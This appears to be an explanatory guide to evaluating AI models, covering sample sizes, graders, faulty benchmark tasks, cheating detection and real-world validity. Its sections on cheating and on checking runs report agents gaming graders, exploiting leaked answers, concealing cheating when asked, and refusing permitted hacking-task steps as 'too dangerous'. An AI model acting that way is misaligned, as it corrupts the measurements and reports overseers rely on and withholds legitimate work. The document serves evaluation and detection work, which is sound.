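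A cheaper compromise is to run every task once and rerun a random sample several times. With 300 tasks, running 100 of them five times and the rest once takes 700 trials, compared with 1,500 for running every task five times. That is enough to estimate how much results vary between runs, but not to identify every unreliable task.

### Saving money and the bias it can add

Discounts don't affect the score, so they are the first thing to look for. Zhu mentions lower prices for cached input, for batches of requests and for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Most other savings change what the evaluator measures, at least slightly.

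#### Pilot runs

A pilot of about 30 tasks shows how many tokens a trial uses, how often the software crashes and how often two models disagree. With these figures, the evaluator can estimate the cost and sample size before the full run. But the estimates are rough. If two models disagree on 24% of all tasks, a pilot of 30 could easily show 16% or 32%, which would suggest a sample of 500 or 1,000 tasks instead of 750. A few very long trials can also account for most of the cost, and a small pilot may miss them.

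A pilot adds bias if the evaluator uses its scores to decide whether to run the full test. An evaluator who continues only when a favoured model is ahead, and then includes the pilot in the final results, will tend to overstate that model's lead. Evaluators can avoid this by using the pilot only to estimate cost and variation, and leaving its tasks out of the reported score.

#### Smaller sets chosen by difficulty

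Tasks that every model solves, or that none solves, don't affect how models rank. Leaving them out reduces the number of trials but widens the gaps between scores. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which earlier models all solved 200 and all failed 100. Running only the other 200 removes 60% of the trials. If model A solves 120 of these and model B solves 100, they score 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. On all 500 tasks, A would score 64% and B 60%, a gap of 4 points, assuming both models solve the 200 tasks that earlier models all solved and fail the 100 that they all failed.

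Removing benchmarks can change the measured gaps between models even when the ranking barely changes. Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into one capability scale, using ten of them to link older and newer models. Removing six of those ten because of possible contamination barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But in one set of estimates, it cut the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms. An evaluator who checks only that a smaller test puts models in the same order could miss a distortion of this size.

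The omitted tasks may also become informative later, because a new model might solve some that all earlier models failed, and a smaller test would miss this. Running a random sample of the omitted tasks on each new model would reveal such changes at little cost. Evaluators should choose which tasks to keep based on models' actual results rather than question writers' difficulty labels, since NIST found that those labels were only weakly related to how difficult GPQA-Diamond questions were for models.

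#### Stopping early

An evaluator may want to stop the whole comparison once one model is clearly ahead, but a lead can appear by chance and disappear later. If two models are equally good and the evaluator checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the tasks, the risk of wrongly declaring a winner rises to about 14%. Requiring a stricter level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%. The lead will still tend to look too large, because the evaluator stops when it happens to be high.

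Stopping a single trial early creates a different bias. A rule that ends trials when the agent seems stuck will lower the scores of models that recover late, and may affect some models more than others. The evaluator can let a random tenth of the trials that the rule would end continue, and see how many succeed. If almost none do, the rule is probably safe.

#### High effort only after low effort fails

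Sun and colleagues tested a strategy of retrying at the highest effort only after a failure. It saved money on most benchmarks, even counting both attempts. The median saving compared with always using the highest effort was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the strategy cut costs for four of the eight models and raised them for the rest. Letting the models choose their own effort level from the task description did not work consistently better than choosing at random.

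An evaluator can use the grader to identify failed tasks and retry them, but the combined result isn't a high-effort score because it includes second attempts. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol scored 83.0% at its highest effort and 88.6% with the retry strategy. This 5.6-point gain is larger than the difference the 750-task comparison was designed to detect, so comparing one model's combined score with another's single-attempt score would be badly unfair.

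An evaluator can correct for this by also running a sample of the low-effort successes at high effort. Suppose a model attempts 400 tasks at low effort for $0.50 each and solves 240. The evaluator reruns the 160 failures at high effort, for $5 each, and the model solves 48. The combined score is 72%. The evaluator then reruns a random 60 of the 240 successes at high effort, and the model solves 57, or 95%. The estimated high-effort score is

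(240 × 0.95 + 48) / 400 = 69%.

This costs $1,300, compared with $2,000 for running all 400 tasks at high effort and $1,000 for the retry strategy without the correction.

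## Grading answers and finding invalid runs

The sample sizes and corrections above are valid only if every trial is graded correctly. If a grader always rejects a certain kind of correct answer, more trials will only make the wrong score look more precise. Some runs are also invalid for reasons that grading the answer can't reveal, such as the agent having found it online.

### Programs, people and language models as graders

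| Grader | What it can judge | How it errs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Exact answers, and behaviour that a test can trigger | Rejects correct answers that its writer didn't expect, and accepts faulty ones that its tests don't cover | Run it on a known solution, a correct solution written differently, and an empty submission |
| Person | Quality, usefulness and subtle mistakes | Works slowly and disagrees with other people | Have several people grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them |
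| Language model | Large numbers of open-ended answers | May favour long answers or ones like its own, and varies between runs | Compare its grades with people's on a representative sample |

In the login example, a patch that locked everyone out would pass both automatic tests. Adding the project's existing tests would catch that patch, but not a working patch that is too messy to maintain. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), human maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected about half, according to the summary in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). METR also had them review the original human fixes, because strict reviewers may reject some of those too.

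Language models used as graders make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, report that these models sometimes start doing the task they are supposed to grade, or describe something that isn't in the transcript. They recommend asking the grader to explain its reasoning before grading and to cite the relevant passage.

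### Checking a model grader against human labels

To check a model grader, the evaluator should draw a sample that includes passes, failures and borderline answers from every model in the comparison, then have people grade it without seeing the model grader's verdicts. One careful person may be enough for objective criteria, but subjective ones need several. If the evaluator changes the grading model, they have to repeat the check.

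A model grader's rate of agreement with experts can be misleading. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested model graders on 200 proofs of Olympiad problems that experts had already marked out of 7. Each grader saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass. The experts failed 143 of the proofs, so a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time.

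Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a proof. A grader that fails everything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at two levels of reasoning effort. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's published figures but don't appear in the paper.

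| | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per proof | About 2,400 | About 10,400 |
| Cost of 200 gradings | $7.07 | $28.61 |
| Agreement with experts | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Kappa | 0.655 | 0.645 |
| Proofs passed that experts failed | 29 | 26 |
| Proofs failed that experts passed | 3 | 6 |

Higher effort quadrupled the cost but left agreement unchanged, because the ten changed verdicts cancelled out. But on a separate sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at extra-high. Even at extra-high effort, it graded the 200 proofs for $0.32, and its agreement averaged 0.851 over four runs. An evaluator should therefore try several models and effort levels on the labelled sample before paying for an expensive grader.

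Gemini's errors were mostly in one direction. At default effort it passed 83 proofs (41.5%), while the experts passed 57 (28.5%), so a score based on its grades would be 13 points too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the grader's average. In its simplest form,

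corrected score = grader's score on all answers + (human score − grader's score on the labelled sample).

If Gemini passed 44% of a much larger set of similar proofs, the corrected score would be 31%. The correction has a standard error of at least 2.7 points, and probably more, since the 200 proofs cover only 30 problems. Each model also needs its own correction if the grader is more lenient with some models than with others.

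Using several graders lets the evaluator choose whether to avoid passing bad answers or rejecting good ones. Grayzel combined three cheap models to grade all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. When a pass required all three, 85.5% of the passes were right, but the graders passed only 77.7% of the good proofs. A majority vote passed 91.2% of the good proofs, but only 74.4% of its passes were right. The best of the three graders on this benchmark was the worst on a second one, so an evaluator can't rely on a grader's record on other tasks.

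### Faulty tasks and contaminated answers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means only an agent with the intended ability can succeed at the task, and outcome validity means the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent succeeds. If either condition fails, a grader can work as written and still give wrong scores.

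The best-documented failure is in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks experts had already screened for such problems in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

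- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, rejecting correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

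The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. But the 82 tasks are 16.4% of the total, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen them in training. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to the login code of Django, a popular web framework. Contamination makes narrow tests even more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a function name that the tests require but the description omits.

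OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

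This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient, and the engineers found them in 9.4% of tasks. The best models had scored 80.3% on the benchmark, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Faulty tests can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and the errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Cheating and internet access

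In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe cheating that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own records. They distinguish solution contamination, where an agent gets hold of the answer during the test, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. Agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark.

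Attempts to cheat may be much more common than successes. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested attempted to cheat in some hacking tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The models didn't consistently acknowledge these attempts when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention them.

Evaluators can prevent many shortcuts before the run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing the later project history, which contains the human fix, and blocking network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar measures and warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. If web research is part of what is being tested, evaluators can't block the internet and have to rely more on checking the records of the run.

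#### Exploitable tasks and agents that exploit them

A task may contain a shortcut that an agent never uses. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by the company Datacurve, in which most models ignored fixes that had been left in the project files and were available to every model. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used them in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, so the leak raised only some models' scores.

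Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) build their method on this distinction in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* They call a protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score, and they divide a failure into three steps: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the score is misleading. If an agent reads a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, the run still counts. A score can also be misleading without exploitation, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

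Their tool, HackDetect, compares the benchmark's rules with the record of a run and picks out suspicious events. A language model judges each event separately, deciding what was exposed, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The tool then checks that the cited evidence exists. Shao and colleagues applied it to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a misleading score |
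|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious runs only) | 106 | 23 (21.7%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 14 (10.8%) |
| Terminal-Bench (suspicious runs only) | 52 | 4 (7.7%) |
| All other sets | 1,567 | 35 (2.2%) |

Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 cases, and without it the overall rate falls from 18% to 5%. Agents on this benchmark mostly found the paper behind a question and copied the solution. This is ordinary research behaviour, but the benchmark was meant to test independent reasoning. The 494 runs are the ones that passed, out of 960. Counting every misleading pass as a failure would lower the pass rate from 51% to 17%, although some of those agents might have solved the problem without the paper.

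Shao and colleagues also measure how much a shortcut adds to a score:

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where the two scores come from the same task with and without the shortcut. In the five cases where they could make this comparison, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are individual cases, so they don't show how much benchmark scores are inflated on average.

On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, the detector found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions. At these rates, if 1,000 runs included ten cases of copying, it would flag about eight of them along with 165 honest runs. The false-alarm rate must be lower on other benchmarks, since the detector flagged none of the 820 runs in five of the sets. Still, a person should read the flagged runs before anyone changes a score.

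### Refusals, crashes and timeouts

Many trials fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and a scoring bug that caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. In their own study of τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had nearly halved the share that agents solved in all five attempts.

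Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-percentage-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Refusals, crashes and timeouts look like wrong answers in a table of passes and failures, so the evaluator has to check the logs for them.

### Checking a run, step by step

The evaluator should begin by running a few tasks to check that the known solution passes and an empty submission fails. The logs should include the grader's input and verdict as well as the model's record. The Network recommends alternating small runs with larger ones until everything works, which costs much less than finding a fault after the full run.

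The next step is to compare the score with published scores for the same model. A large difference may point to a bug or a badly served model, but it may also come from a different set of tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. It estimates that this changes GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points and that the effect can't exceed 3.2 points.

The third step is to read transcripts, including some successes. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at trials that ended close to a limit and successes with suspiciously few steps. In their example, they read some of the failures on hacking tasks because scores were unexpectedly low, and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway.

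The fourth step is to scan every transcript automatically, because reading only a sample can easily miss rare problems. If 0.3% of runs contain successful cheating, someone who reads 50 transcripts has only a 14% chance of seeing a case. Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. For cheating, CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a rubric with the known risks of each benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new.

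Evaluators need to validate the scanner as they would a grader. They should label some transcripts it flagged and some it didn't, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. The scanner may also miss a model that recognises a test without saying so.

The last step is to apply a rule for excluding or rerunning trials, which the evaluator should have written into the plan before the full run.

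### How the exclusion rule can change a ranking

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | 20 |
| Timed out | 10 | 25 |
| Score if timeouts count as failures | 60% | 55% |
| Score if the evaluator drops timeouts | 67% | 73% |

A leads by 5 points if timeouts count as failures, but B leads by about 7 if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them helps B because it removes 25 tasks that B didn't solve, and these are probably harder than average.

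The right score depends on what caused the timeouts. If B was slow and the time limit reflects real use, B failed those tasks. But if a provider outage caused 20 of its timeouts, the evaluator should rerun those 20 tasks. If B then solves 12 of them, its score is 67% and it really is ahead.

A rule for the most common cases could look like this:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider or harness failed | Rerun with the same settings, up to a fixed number of times |
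| The model reached a limit that is part of the test | Grade the work it has done, or count a failure |
| The model refused | Count a failure when predicting a user's results; report refusals separately when measuring ability |
| The task is faulty | Remove it for every model, and report the scores with and without it |
| The agent cheated | Count a failure, report how often it happened, and rerun after closing the shortcut if possible |

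The evaluator should rerun every trial affected by a fault, including any that passed. Rerunning only the failures would give some models extra chances. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a crash caused by the model's program using too much memory. The rule should specify who decides these cases, and that person should not know which model was running.

How an evaluation scores cheating can matter more than which model it tests. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. R&D World reports that METR also got an estimate of 71 hours by discarding the attempts that involved cheating. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to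 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

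## Checking that scores predict performance in real use

A score may be a poor guide to everyday work even if the evaluator grades every trial correctly and removes every invalid run. In the login example, the model starts with a description of the flaw, works alone and has to pass two automatic tests. In a company, the same problem might begin with a customer complaining that a stranger has read their messages. A programmer would have to find the cause, check whether other parts of the site share the faulty code, and revise the fix after a colleague objected.

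### Narrowing the gaps between test and use

Benchmark writers tend to choose tasks that they can collect and grade easily, so the mix rarely matches anyone's actual work. An evaluator can correct for this by sorting a month of real requests into types and weighting the test scores to match:

predicted success = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …,

where f is each type's share of the real work and s is the model's score on that type. Suppose 90% of a bank's requests are call-centre questions and 10% are credit memos, which assess a borrower's finances. Model A scores 70% on the questions and 90% on the memos, while model B scores 80% and 60%. A leads by 80% to 70% in a plain average, but B should do better at the bank, by 78% to 72%.

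Test tasks also tend to include fuller instructions than people usually give. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the announcement of a coding benchmark, quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster version of part of a software library. The prompt lists features the agent can ignore, describes the hidden checks and states the required 5,000-fold speed-up. An evaluator can measure how much such detail helps by running each task twice, once with full instructions and once with the request as a user would write it.

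The grader may need to change when the prompt is shortened, because it is unfair to test for details that only the longer prompt mentioned. OpenAI points out that the bug reports and fixes behind many coding tasks came from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. As a result, the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match once they become an isolated task.

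Those exchanges also give human contributors help that the model doesn't get. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench Verified realistic because the model sees the code before the fix and the description of the problem, as a maintainer would. But a human contributor can also ask questions and respond to a review. An evaluator can allow a fixed number of rounds of feedback, report the score after each round, and count the reviewer's time as a cost.

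To check what counts as success, the evaluator can ask people who would use the work to judge a random sample without knowing its source. The evaluator can then use their verdicts to correct the automatic grader's average, as in the Olympiad proofs example. Recording later outcomes also helps, such as whether the company still uses the code a month after accepting it.

Finally, scores may not predict performance in real use if price leads users to choose a different reasoning effort from the one tested. FrontierCode 2.0's main comparison shows each model at its best reasoning effort. A buyer should look at results for the setting they would pay for, and include the cost of checking the work.

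### Building test scenarios from experts' use cases

An evaluator outside an industry may not know what people in it use AI for. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out and turn the answers into test scenarios. The team, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, tried it on the US financial sector.

The researchers began with a worksheet covering the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of success. Users include people the system affects indirectly, such as loan applicants. The researchers sent the worksheet to 17 experts and then interviewed them in groups of two to four from the same organisation, usually for an hour. The experts described six main uses, including call-centre support, credit memos and reports of suspicious transactions.

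Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded the six uses into 107 scenarios in three steps, and two researchers checked every scenario:

1. The model wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario. The researchers checked that each was realistic and different from the others.
2. It added the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures of success. The researchers checked these for accuracy and completeness.
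3. It wrote a short story of someone using the system, and an objective for the evaluators. The researchers checked that both were ready for use in an evaluation.

Checking after each step stops an unrealistic idea from growing into a detailed and plausible scenario. The researchers also wrote a rubric for judging the finished scenarios, with criteria such as enough detail in the story and a measurable objective, but they haven't yet formally tested it with experts.

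The method is a good way to find tasks that a benchmark writer would miss, but it doesn't show how common they are. Each use case produced about the same number of scenarios, so an evaluator would have to weight the scenarios by how often they occur. All six use cases were also internal to the firms, perhaps because the experts were reluctant to discuss tools that customers see. To turn a scenario into a test, the evaluator also has to add data, tools and a grader.

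Some outcomes are hard to grade. A bank can count how many suspicious-transaction reports its staff file with AI's help, but it can't easily link those reports to what the police later do. Choong and colleagues have so far prepared scenarios for future evaluations, so there is no evidence yet that scores on them predict results at a bank any better than an ordinary benchmark would.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

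METR (2026) compared scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a practical standard, whether project maintainers would merge a patch, meaning accept it into the project. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, along with 47 of the original human fixes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

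The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap was 34.9 points without the adjustment.

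Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. Still, the result is strong evidence that a 60% score doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real bug reports by itself.

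It's less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference.

An evaluator also can't correct every model's score by subtracting 24 points. The maintainers reviewed 63 test-passing patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61 from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, so the three models did about equally well on the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models, which would matter to a team maintaining the code.

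### How FrontierCode 2.0 scores the maintainer's judgement

Cognition, which sells coding agents, asks maintainers to write down their standards once so that software can apply them to any patch. Having maintainers review every new model's patches would be slow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the method, which version 2.0 largely keeps.

For each task, a maintainer lists criteria and gives each a weight. Some are blockers, meaning faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. The others cover qualities such as readability. The score can be written as

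score = b × (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights),

where b is 1 if the patch meets every blocker and 0 if it misses any.

In the login example, suppose the blockers carry 70% of the weight. A patch that meets all of them and half the remaining weight scores 85%. If the phone app's login has the same flaw and the patch fixes only the website, the patch scores zero, however neat it is. Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on this kind of thoroughness, and the agent has to infer the need for it from the request and the code. Its tasks have 43% more blockers than before.

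Several kinds of grader apply the criteria. Ordinary tests check what the program does, and another check limits which files the patch may change. The agent must also write its own tests, which must fail on the original code to show that they detect the flaw. A language model judges style. For some complex tasks, a language model also adjusts the reference tests to fit the names in the agent's solution. This addresses the problem of narrow tests, which OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but the model could adjust the tests wrongly.

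Version 2.0 separates models more clearly than version 1.1. On version 1.1, Cognition scored eight models between 43.9% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, the same models range from 17.7% for Kimi K3 to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition has an interest in the results because it sells a competing model, SWE-2, though SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on version 2.0.

It's less certain that the scores match what maintainers accept. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch that printed the right warnings but failed a blocker because it sent the later lines directly to the screen instead of through the new function. The maintainer had a sensible reason for requiring the function, since it might change. But METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well have accepted the patch. The reference solution also differs from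 the project's merged code in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks. Some of those changes repair faults that the project had missed, so the benchmark's standard may be higher than everyday practice.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the agent as working autonomously, so the score doesn't measure how well a model responds to a reviewer. The best way to check whether scores predict performance in real use would be to send patches to live projects, with the maintainers' consent, and see whether maintainers merge the high-scoring ones more often.

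### Trials that measure people's work

A model can write acceptable code and still not save anyone time, because people have to write the request, wait and check the result. A randomised controlled trial measures the effect on time directly by randomly choosing who can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Although the leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on their own, the developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

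That result applies to experienced people using tools from early 2025. A progress report from METR (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds developers up. Repeating the original design becomes harder as people rely more on AI, because those who benefit most may refuse to take part or hold back tasks they don't want to do without it. The trial would then understate the benefit.

One solution is to give every participant AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

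Giving everyone the same task removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison, but the result is specific to that task. The 1.8 also compares two models, not working with AI and working without it. A speed-up on one coding task can't be applied to a researcher's whole job, because if coding takes half of their week, even instant coding could at most double their output.

#### Standards for uplift studies

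Uplift usually means the improvement in what people can do when they have AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) complains that organisations define it differently, which makes studies hard to combine. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has used the term for harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. The paper offers 33 guidelines based on five principles:

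- Construct validity rules out treating longer answers, for instance, as proof of better reasoning.
- Internal validity means that the AI caused the difference. Researchers should check whether the group without AI used it secretly, and keep the model version fixed during the study.
- External validity requires researchers to state which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- Statistical conclusion validity means that the data are strong enough for the claim.
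- Transparency means that others can see the model version, prompts and analysis, and repeat the work.

For new causal claims, the paper sets the significance level at 0.005 in place of the usual 0.05. This makes false discoveries rarer, but it also makes trials more expensive. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in the time a job takes. The number of people needed in each group is

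n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²,

where σ is the spread of people's times on a logarithmic scale and δ is the effect on the same scale, here −ln 0.8, or 0.223. If σ is 0.5, about two-thirds of people take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time. The trial then needs 79 people per group at the 0.05 level and 134 at 0.005. With eight hours each at $100 an hour, participants' pay comes to about $126,000 or $214,000. Letting each person do some tasks with AI and some without, as METR did in its first trial, can cut these numbers a lot because it removes differences between people.

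The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on guidance for evaluating uplift. It released a draft for public comment on November 24, 2026, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. The comment period runs until February 22, 2027, so the advice may still change. The draft is separate from NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, so evaluators who want to report both a benchmark score and an uplift estimate will have two documents to consult.

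### Research acceleration at Anthropic

A third approach is to study whether an organisation achieves more after it adopts AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

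METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain.

These numbers don't show whether benchmark scores predict real results, because they measure progress with an index of benchmark scores. If newer models improved more on tests than on ordinary work, the index would overstate the gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

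The cause is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power would make it twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half once the extra computing power is counted. This depends on why Anthropic bought the extra computing power. If it did so only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would deserve some indirect credit.

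Outsiders can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the study drew on much more than staff opinions. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The developers who felt faster while working more slowly are a good example of that difficulty.

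### What the stronger designs cost

Two other designs come closer to real use than an ordinary benchmark. In an expert comparison on paid work, a professional and a model each do a job that someone would normally pay for, and other experts choose the better result without knowing which is which. If each of 100 jobs takes a professional six hours at $100 an hour, and three experts each spend an hour judging it at the same rate, testing the first model costs $90,000. Each later model costs $30,000, because the evaluator can reuse the human work. The comparison shows whether the finished product is good enough, but not how much time a buyer would spend explaining the job or correcting mistakes. METR suspects that the lessons of its merge review also apply to such tests.

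Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long task in the real world and researchers study closely what it did. For example, an agent might maintain a small software project for a month, dealing with real users and bug reports. Researchers could see how it handles problems that no benchmark writer had planned for. But they can usually afford only a few runs. One success in one run shows that the task is possible, but an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could also produce that result. Researchers also have to report any human help, such as with a payment or an identity check.

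| Design | Main cost | Time | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge review | Maintainers' hours; METR's needed 343 reviews | Repeats for every new model | Good with the same tasks and reviewers |
| Criteria written in advance, as in FrontierCode | More than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the original 150 tasks | Long to build, quick to reuse | High, while the tasks stay secret |
| Expert comparison on paid work | About $90,000 for the first model in the example above | As long as the jobs and the judging take | Good if the jobs and judges stay the same |
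| Randomised trial | About $126,000 in participants' pay in the example above | Often long enough for newer models to appear | High between groups, low between studies |
| Open-world evaluation | Staff time to run and study each attempt | Days to months per attempt | Low, because the world changes between runs |
| Study of an organisation | About 27 person-weeks for METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | Low, and others may be unable to check the evidence |

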